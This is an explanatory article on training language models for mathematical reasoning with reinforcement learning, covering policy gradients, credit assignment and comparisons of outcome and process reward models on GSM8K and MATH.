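# Training language models to reason with rewards from verifiers and reward models

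## Multistep reasoning as a sequence of decisions

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from those probabilities. Pretraining teaches the network to imitate existing text, including mathematics. Developers of reasoning models then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own behavior rather than from worked examples. The model attempts problems, a procedure scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more probable. When an automatic check of correctness supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

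Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a short loop in which training samples several answers to each of many questions, changes the network's weights to favor the correct ones, and repeats this over the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. Updating on whether an answer was right is close to the definition of reinforcement learning, and research systems did something like it with language models from 2022 on. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek (January 2025) were the first successful deployments of it. The step that needs more explanation is how training uses a single grade for a page of algebra to change the probability of each word on the page.

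### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a rule that gives the next state after an action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what comes next. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

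*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) fits a language model into this scheme. The state is the problem plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state. The policy is the language model itself. The episode ends when the text reaches a fixed token budget; in practice, it also ends when the model emits a special end marker. A rollout is one complete solution sampled from the policy in this way.

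The transition is deterministic, which is unusual. When a robot reaches for a cup, the cup may slip, and a chess program's next position depends on its opponent's move. When a model works through an algebra problem, nothing outside it affects the next state, and all the randomness comes from sampling its own tokens. The Markov condition also holds almost by construction, because the state is the entire text.

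The usual reward is 0 for every token except the last, where it is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of solving the problem. Wachi and colleagues point out that this reward is the same whether the solution arrives early or late. They prefer a variant that gives a reward of 1 for every token of the budget from the first correct solution onward. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the total reward is 601 if the solution arrives at token 400 and 101 if it arrives at token 900. Both rewards use the same correctness check, but the second also trains the policy to reach a solution in fewer tokens.

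Tokens are a very fine unit for reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how such training distributes credit, puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Almost none of those tokens is a decision in the ordinary sense. A coarser description treats each reasoning step as an action, where a step is a line, a sentence, or a chunk of text that ends at a delimiter. The state is then the problem plus the steps written so far, and the transition appends a step. *TDRM* (2025), which trains reward models for reasoning, counts each new sentence as an action and combines a reward at every step with one at the end. A drawback of the coarser unit, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes, is that the set of possible actions becomes infinite, whereas the set of possible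 tokens is only as large as the vocabulary. Using steps also requires deciding where each one ends.

The rest of this explanation uses an invented example in which a policy must count the two-digit numbers that contain the digit 7. The answer is 18, because ten numbers have a 7 in the tens place, nine have one in the units place, and 77 is in both groups. Suppose that 60% of the time the policy starts by counting both groups correctly, and that it then reaches 18 in 80% of cases. When it fails from there, it has usually forgotten that 77 was counted twice and answers 19. The other 40% of the time, it starts by counting ten numbers in each group, wrongly including 07 in the second. It then reaches 18 only 5% of the time, either by noticing the mistake or by making a second one that cancels it. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50.

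The unit of action can also be the whole solution. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for this choice in training on human feedback, because the reward arrives only once the text is complete and modeling each token as a separate action may add needless complexity. Since no new information arrives during generation and the reward depends only on the finished text, the policy is in effect choosing one solution from an enormous list. In reinforcement learning, a problem with one choice and one payoff is called a bandit. The payoff here also depends on the question, so *SeeUPO* (2026) calls this kind of task a contextual bandit. Treating the solution as one action also explains why language-model training almost always omits the discount that standard reinforcement learning applies to later rewards. As Lambert explains, the reward scores the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to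 count its early tokens for less.

### The objective and its gradient

Training looks for weights θ that make the expected reward high, usually minus a penalty for straying:

J(θ) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward of a rollout, E[R] is its average over problems and over rollouts from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over text sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that text and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one, according to Lambert, leaves it freer to change in ways that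 increase reward.

Suppose that training raises the probability of the correct opening in the counting problem from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The probability of success rises from 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65, a gain of 0.15. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.009, far less than the gain, so the change improves the objective. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.18, more than the gain, and a smaller change would give a higher objective.

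To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know which way to push the weights. Leaving the penalty aside, the answer is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The derivation has three steps. First, the expected reward is the sum, over every possible solution, of its probability times its reward, and changing the weights affects only the probabilities. Second, the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over solutions drawn from the model, which a computer can estimate by sampling. Third, the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. For each token in a rollout, the resulting update moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, in proportion to the reward.

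The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the algorithm needs only a number for each finished solution. Any program or person can provide that number.

The estimate is noisy because it rests on a handful of rollouts, and rewards of 0 and 1 put every sample at an extreme. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the action, and use R − b in place of R. This does not change the average gradient. If 10 were added to every reward, for example, every sampled action would get an extra upward push. But the probabilities in any state must sum to one, so pushing one action up pushes the others down. Rare actions are sampled less often than common ones, but each push on a rare action shifts the balance more, so the extra pushes cancel exactly when averaged over all possible samples. Over the few samples in a real batch they do not cancel, and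 they leave noise unrelated to which action was better. Subtracting a typical reward removes most of this noise. A solution then has to do better than usual to become more likely, and a failed solution, which would have had no effect with a reward of 0, becomes less likely.

*Back to Basics* recommends the average of all rewards so far in training as a simple baseline. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, including the reward of the rollout being scored. With either baseline, the policy learns nothing from a problem when every rollout earns the same reward and the baseline equals that reward. Wachi and colleagues cite experiments in which training worked best on problems the policy solved about half the time.

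Practical algorithms also limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, divides a token's new probability by its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, PPO removes the incentive to move it further from 1.

### Value, advantage and credit

The best baseline depends on the solution so far. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected reward if the current policy completes the solution from there. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it, minus the value of the state where the policy took it. Because the next state is the old text with the action appended, and the reward comes only at the end, the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

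The value is 0.50 before the first step of the counting problem, 0.80 after the correct opening, and 0.05 after the wrong one. So the correct opening has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, and the wrong one has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45. The policy takes the correct opening 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, so the average advantage is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. This average is zero for any state and any policy, because the value is itself the average over the policy's actions. An advantage measures an action relative to the policy's average in that state, so it changes as the policy changes. If training raises the probability of the correct opening to 80%, the starting value becomes 0.65 and the advantage of the correct opening falls to +0.15.

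Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result is the problem of credit assignment, and here the one-action view costs something. With a baseline of 0.5, that view gives +0.5 to every token of a successful solution and −0.5 to every token of a failed one. A hundred rollouts of the counting problem would divide, on average, like this:

| First step | Final answer | Rollouts | Score under the one-action view | Advantage of the first step |
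|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 48 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| Correct | Wrong | 12 | −0.5 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | Correct | 2 | +0.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 38 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

In 14 of the 100 rollouts, the shared score pushes the first step in the wrong direction, because it is negative for 12 correct openings and positive for 2 incorrect ones. The average score still has the right sign. It is (48 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.5) / 60 = +0.30 over the 60 rollouts with a correct opening, and −0.45 over the other 40. The one-action view therefore does not bias the training, but it takes many rollouts to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

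The amount of repetition needed depends on the variance of the updates, which can be calculated for this example. If one adjustable number sets the odds between the two openings, as the output layer of a language model does, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.4 for the correct opening and −0.6 for the wrong one. The average update is 0.18 whether the weight is the raw reward, the reward minus a baseline of 0.5, or the true advantage. The variance of a single rollout's update is about 0.052 with the raw reward, 0.028 with the baseline and 0.005 with the advantage. Subtracting the baseline therefore nearly halves the variance, and using the advantage, which requires knowing the value of the intermediate state, reduces it by another factor of five.

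Step-level advantages also distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout, which the final score cannot do. The advantages in any rollout add up to the final reward minus the starting value. In the two rollouts that recover from a bad opening, the opening has an advantage of −0.45, and the advantages of the steps that correct it total +0.95. The one-action view assigns +0.5 to both the opening and the correction.

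The trainer has to estimate the values of intermediate states. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict them. Another approach is to complete the solution many times from an intermediate state and count the successes, as Math-Shepherd does to label steps. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, builds a training method on going back to intermediate states. The model identifies the step where its own failed solution went wrong, the algorithm samples several new continuations from that point, and the differences among their rewards indicate the value of the decision there. This method outperformed both standard GRPO and a version that returned to random steps, across several models and benchmarks, so at least some of the information lost by assigning credit uniformly can be recovered. For short solutions, Zhang says that giving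 every token the same advantage is crude but works.

Rewarding only complete success gives a weaker training signal as tasks get longer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tasks made of n sub-problems, each of which the policy solves with probability p. If only a complete success earns a reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2), so it shrinks exponentially as n grows. With 20 sub-problems and p = 1/2, the policy solves all of them about once in a million attempts, and every other attempt scores zero, even if it fails only on the last sub-problem. The paper's alternative method rewards each segment of a solution according to how many new intermediate results it reaches from a reference solution. On very hard mathematics problems, this improved the model, while rewarding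 only the final answer did not. The method requires a reference solution for every problem, whereas checking only the final answer does not.

### Where the reward comes from

In most training for mathematics and logic, the reward comes from one of five sources. An answer checker is a short program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with a stored reference answer. In an example of Lambert's, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and writes its result in a box, and the program returns 1 if the box contains 77. A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, tests every inference in a proof the model has written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if all of them hold. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a network that learns from solutions whose final answers are labeled right or wrong, and outputs the probability that a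 new solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step of a new solution. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions to evaluate a solution and returns a verdict, often with reasons.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) groups rewards by whether they come from rules, trained models or the policy's feedback on its own work. The word "verifier" covers all of these sources when they judge correctness.

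Verifiers and reward models differ in which errors they can detect. An answer checker gives full marks to a solution of the counting problem that reaches 18 through two mistakes that cancel, and an outcome reward model (ORM) has the same weakness because its labels are based on final answers. A process reward model (PRM) can give the bad step a low score, but step labels are expensive to collect from people. Language models used as judges can grade work that has no reference answer, though Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than models trained for scoring on tests of reward models. Any verifier except a formal proof checker will sometimes accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

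A PRM's score and a value both attach a number to a partial solution, but the PRM predicts whether a step is correct, while the value predicts how likely this policy is to solve the problem. If the model starts the counting problem by stating that there are 90 two-digit numbers, the step is true and a good PRM will score it highly. But if the step leaves the chance of success at 50%, its advantage is zero. A policy rewarded for each correct step can therefore earn reward without getting closer to the answer. Fu and colleagues give this as a reason to reward progress toward the goal instead of logical correctness.

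### Training on a reward and selecting with a verifier

A verifier can improve results without changing the model. The model samples several complete solutions, and the verifier scores them and selects the one with the highest score. In the counting problem, the chance that at least one of four independent solutions is right is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy from 50% to 94% with the same policy. Selecting the most common answer among the samples takes less computation and needs no verifier. Training moves probability toward good openings, so that a single sample succeeds more often and the model can later run without a verifier. Selection requires extra computation on every question for as long as the model is in use, whereas most of the computation for training happens once.

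A flawed verifier also does different damage in selection and in training. During selection, it can only choose badly among solutions written by an unchanged policy. The damage grows with the number of samples because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that pass the check, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* gives this as a reason for diminishing returns from heavier sampling. During training, if the verifier accepts some kind of wrong solution, the gradient makes the policy produce that kind more often, so the next batch contains more of it to reward. Success at picking the best of several samples is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will remain reliable as a training signal.

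### Rewards from human preferences

The mathematics above came to language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers used to make chatbots helpful and polite. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score r. It predicts that people will prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and no point on the scale means "correct". *From r to Q* (2024) formulates this kind of training both with the whole response as one action and with each token as an action. The formalism is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an arithmetic check.

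In practice, it matters whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier. A question such as what opportunity cost means in economics has no reference answer, so a learned preference is about the best reward available. But a reward model only approximates what people want and is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so a policy that drifts far from the text in those comparisons can find responses that score well but read badly. The KL penalty limits that drift by keeping the policy close to the model it started from. The case for the penalty is weaker with an answer checker, which applies the same test to any text, however unfamiliar. Lambert observes that use of the penalty has declined with the move to verifiable rewards and that many adaptations of the older code for reasoning turn it off entirely, a choice that relies on the checker being right.

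## Grade-school word problems: rewarding the final answer or each step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at Google's DeepMind (2022) trained one language model in several ways, some rewarding final answers and others rewarding steps, and had people check the reasoning as well as the results. They call their study the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Both approaches produced about the same number of wrong answers. The reasoning behind the right answers differed more, but it is hard to say by how much.

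Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K at OpenAI, along with the outcome reward model (ORM) that DeepMind later adapted. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict that label after every token. At test time it scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400 and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct.

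### Labels for answers and labels for steps

DeepMind's two reward models both output a probability of "correct" after each step, but they learn from different labels. In the ORM's training data, every step of a solution has the same label, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference. In the process reward model (PRM) data, a step is labeled correct if the solution contains no major mistake up to that point.

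Human annotators had to label the steps. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. All earlier steps count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. In the counting problem from the previous section, 12 of 100 rollouts start correctly but then usually leave 77 counted twice. The ORM's labels mark those 12 correct openings as incorrect, while the PRM's mark them as correct.

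Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. After cleaning the data, the team had 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The ORM could learn from 96 sampled solutions to each of about 7,000 problems, because a program labeled them. Because the step-labeled set was so small, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights. The PRM had therefore already learned from several hundred thousand answer labels before training on step labels.

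### Three versions of expert iteration

The policy learned by expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for the board game Hex. In that system, a slow search guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, the improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats. For word problems, the search samples many candidates and chooses among them, and the imitation is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen ones.

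Uesato and colleagues tried three ways of choosing solutions. Answer filtering samples 96 complete solutions to a problem and keeps only those with the right final answer. The ORM version also samples 96 solutions but keeps the one the ORM scores highest. The PRM version builds a solution step by step, sampling 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one the PRM scores highest.

Answer filtering imitates the solutions that reach the right answer and discards the rest. Fine-tuning on a solution raises the log-probability of its tokens, so this amounts to a policy-gradient update with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. In the counting problem, 50 of 100 rollouts pass the filter, of which 48 open correctly and 2 do not. A policy that imitated those 50 perfectly would always answer 18, but 4% of its solutions would still open with the wrong count, the same share as among right answers before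 training. Answer filtering can therefore remove wrong answers without reducing flawed reasoning among the right ones. Choosing steps with a PRM acts on the opening itself, since some of the 96 candidates will almost certainly be correct and a good PRM will score them higher.

The team applied both answer filtering and the ORM method to each of two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The only human-written reasoning given to the prompted version was five worked examples. The fine-tuned version was trained to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of step supervision. The team applied the PRM method only to the fine-tuned version, because the runs from the prompted version used no human step labels.

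### Final-answer error and trace error

Final-answer error is the share of problems answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one incorrect step. Human raters estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per system. For each of the main results in the table, the system sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote on the answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

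| Starting model | Reward used in training | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answer | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Fine-tuned | None | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompted | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Fine-tuned | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
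| Fine-tuned | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The top two rows compare learning from answers alone with imitating human solutions. Final-answer error is nearly equal, although an answer label is one to four tokens long and a written solution runs to hundreds. Trace error is much higher for the model that learned from answers. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question covers two days. That model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

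Uesato and colleagues report a best trace error of 12.4% from training directly on final answers, compared with 3.4% for the best system trained on an ORM and 3.8% for the best trained on a PRM. The 12.4% applies only to runs that started from the prompted model. When the model had first imitated human solutions, training on final answers and selecting with the ORM gave 3.7%, close to the other two. Much of that improvement comes from selection. Without reinforcement learning, switching from majority voting to the ORM cut the fine-tuned model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

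The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the upper figure if either did. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200. Even the fall from 12.4% to 5.5%, when the ORM replaces the answer check as the training reward, depends on errors that only one rater marked. The improvement disappears when only errors that both raters found are counted, with figures of 2.1% and 2.6%. The gap between the top two rows remains on that stricter count, at 7.9% against 4.8%.

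Training helps most when the model gets a single attempt. The fine-tuned model, choosing the most probable token each time, answered 41.1% of problems incorrectly. Training on final answers lowered this to 35.0%, training on the PRM to 34.4% and training on the ORM to 31.2%. When a reward model chose among 96 samples, the best training lowered the error rate by only about two percentage points.

### Why the outcome reward model agreed with the step labels

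The ORM was trained on answer labels, but surprisingly, its predictions matched step labels more often. On solutions that people had annotated, they matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels 77% of the time.

Some of this is expected. When a solution starts correctly and fails later, the answer label on the opening is "incorrect", but the opening contains no sign of the failure. In the counting problem, a correct opening has an 80% chance of leading to success, so a well-trained ORM will output about 0.8 there, which agrees with the step label but not the answer label. However, the pattern also held on the last step, where the two labels differ only if a right answer rests on flawed reasoning, so this can't be the whole explanation. The ORM tended to give such solutions lower scores, even though they counted as correct under its training labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect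 that a model can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare.

They also warn that this may be specific to the kind of problem. If a wrong step almost never leads to the right answer, answer labels are nearly as informative about reasoning as step labels, and an ORM can learn from the many solutions in which the two agree. This is true of grade-school arithmetic but not of harder mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training look for the first error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. On the hardest set, more than half of the solutions labelled "correct" by their answers would therefore contain flawed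 reasoning.

Those figures also depend on human judgment, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts could not agree. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained small models on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning, and more than half of those solutions contained no arithmetic mistake but used the wrong quantities in a step. The models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so correct answers can come with invalid reasoning even when no reward encourages it.

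### PRM800K: step labels on a larger scale

OpenAI returned to the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the collection they stopped at the first negative one. The team mainly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since the PRM must have misscored at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

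The PRM's score for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the individual steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, so the score slightly favors short solutions. Selecting the solution with the highest PRM score from 1,860 per problem gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM outperformed both the ORM and majority voting, and the gap grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

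Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning out of scope, so the 78.2% comes from using the PRM only to select among solutions. Training a policy on the PRM might have amplified its blind spots. In one probability problem, for example, it accepted a solution that counted 5 favorable outcomes where there were 10.

The main comparison was also uneven, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers and labeled the same solutions in three ways. Labels marking the first mistake worked best, followed by labels for whether a solution contained any mistake, and then labels from checking the final answer. The ORM is thus at a disadvantage both because answer checks pass some flawed solutions and because a single label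 for a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong.

Step labels won clearly here but had made little difference to final answers at DeepMind, and Lightman and colleagues point to the quantity of labels as the reason. In their smaller experiment, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of answer supervision, and DeepMind had compared 1,560 annotated solutions with hundreds of thousands of automatic labels. The harder problems may also have contributed, but the PRM led in every difficulty quintile of the test set, including the easiest, so quantity is the better-supported explanation. Math-Shepherd later derived step labels automatically to get the quantity without human annotators.

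### A rerun with a small model in 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, made the comparison again on GSM8K, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. This open model has half a billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of DeepMind's. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.73% accuracy on the test set, and rewarding only the final answer gave 53.75%.

The human solutions in GSM8K spell out each calculation, so a program, rather than a person or a trained model, judged the policy's steps against them. The reward was the fraction of steps that matched an expected intermediate result, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

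This measures how closely a rollout matches one particular solution. Suppose the reference solution to the counting problem has three steps: 10 numbers have a 7 in the tens place, 9 have a 7 in the units place, and 10 + 9 − 1 = 18. A rollout with the same first two steps but a final answer of 19 matches two steps out of three and scores 0.67. Another rollout counts the 72 two-digit numbers without a 7 and subtracts them from 90. It reaches the right answer in two steps, but at most one of them matches the reference, so it scores no more than 0.5.

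A crude step reward can still help a weak model because it gives partial credit. Palandye and colleagues sampled five rollouts per problem. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all five rollouts fail in 59% of groups (0.9⁵), and an answer reward gives GRPO no training signal from those groups. A step reward will usually still score the better failed rollouts above the worse ones.

Accuracy improved, but the reasoning did not. In the detailed results, from 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% for the untrained one. These results conflict with the abstract's claim that step rewards led to more valid steps. The step-rewarded model's solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. A mixed reward with 90% of the weight on steps produced the highest share of well-formed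 solutions, 60%, with an accuracy of 61.10%.

These samples are small, and automatic grading of reasoning is unreliable at this level. Palandye and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify errors. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) had used GPT-4o for a similar task, with the same policy model and dataset, and GPT-4o's labels matched human annotation only 57.8% of the time. Based on those unreliable labels, the paper found that training on final answers alone had made the reasoning more coherent.

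The ten-point gap in accuracy is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone, since sampling error on 1,319 problems is about 1.4 points for each figure. But Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. Putting 10% of the weight on steps gave 49.30%, worse than putting none on them. They interpret this as a conflict between the two signals, but ordinary variation of four or five points between runs would produce the same result. The 33.13% they report for the untrained model also doesn't show how much training improved accuracy, because that model had to answer without writing out any steps. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it answered that way.

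The result is probably weak evidence about larger models on the same problems. A stronger policy seldom fails five times in a row on grade-school arithmetic, so partial credit helps less. In DeepMind's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, the best system trained with an ORM and the best trained with a PRM differed by 0.2 percentage points in final-answer error.

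## Math-Shepherd: scoring a step by completing the solution many times

OpenAI's PRM800K contains about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions without human annotators, using only problems with known final answers. To label a step, they gave the solution up to that point to a language model called the completer, which finished it several times. A program then counted how many of the finished solutions reached the right answer. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels because they are estimated by repeated random sampling.

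### From completions to labels

With N completions from a given step, the label y can take two forms:

Soft label: y = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

Hard label: y = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

In the counting problem from the first section, the policy succeeds 80% of the time after the correct opening and 5% of the time after the wrong one. If the same model is also the completer, the soft labels average 0.80 and 0.05. With eight completions, the hard label almost always equals 1 for the correct opening, but it also equals 1 about 34% of the time for the wrong one (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

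The process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict the labels. If rᵢ is its score for step i, between 0 and 1, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

For a label of 1, the loss is near zero when the score is near 1 and grows without limit as the score falls toward 0. For a soft label of 0.8, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.8, so a PRM trained on soft labels learns to predict the success rate. A PRM trained on hard labels learns to predict the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds, which is a much more lenient standard.

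Wang and colleagues used hard labels, mainly because these fit into ordinary language-model training, with one reserved token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". Verifiers trained on soft labels did about as well. The solutions came from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, generated eight completions per step. At five steps per solution, that would be nearly 18 million completions, which takes a lot of computing but is still cheaper than paying people.

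### Training with a reward after every step

The team trained policies against this PRM with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. The first section described how PPO limits the size of each update. The full objective it maximizes is:

J = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

Here ρₜ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and Aₜ is its estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the policy sampled an opening with probability 0.6 and a positive advantage. Raising the opening's probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.72, where ρₜ is 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is constant, so raising the probability further doesn't increase this rollout's contribution to the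 objective. If an update has instead lowered the probability to 0.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so raising the probability again still increases the objective.

Math-Shepherd rewards the model with the PRM's score at the end of every step, instead of giving a single reward at the end of the solution. The table shows accuracy when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
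|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement even without step rewards. In all four columns, PPO with an outcome reward model (ORM) gives between 61% and 67% of the total gain. Step rewards add the rest, a small gain of 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

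These accuracies are now out of date. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model of about the same size, scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH by majority vote over eight samples.

The PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting after the policy was trained with PPO. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 of Mistral-7B's solutions gave 37.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, the PRM gave 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy, and they left retraining it in rounds for later work.

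### What the completions measure

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance that a particular completer will succeed from a given step. This is a value, as defined in the first section, not a measure of whether the step is valid. The label for the same step changes with the completer.

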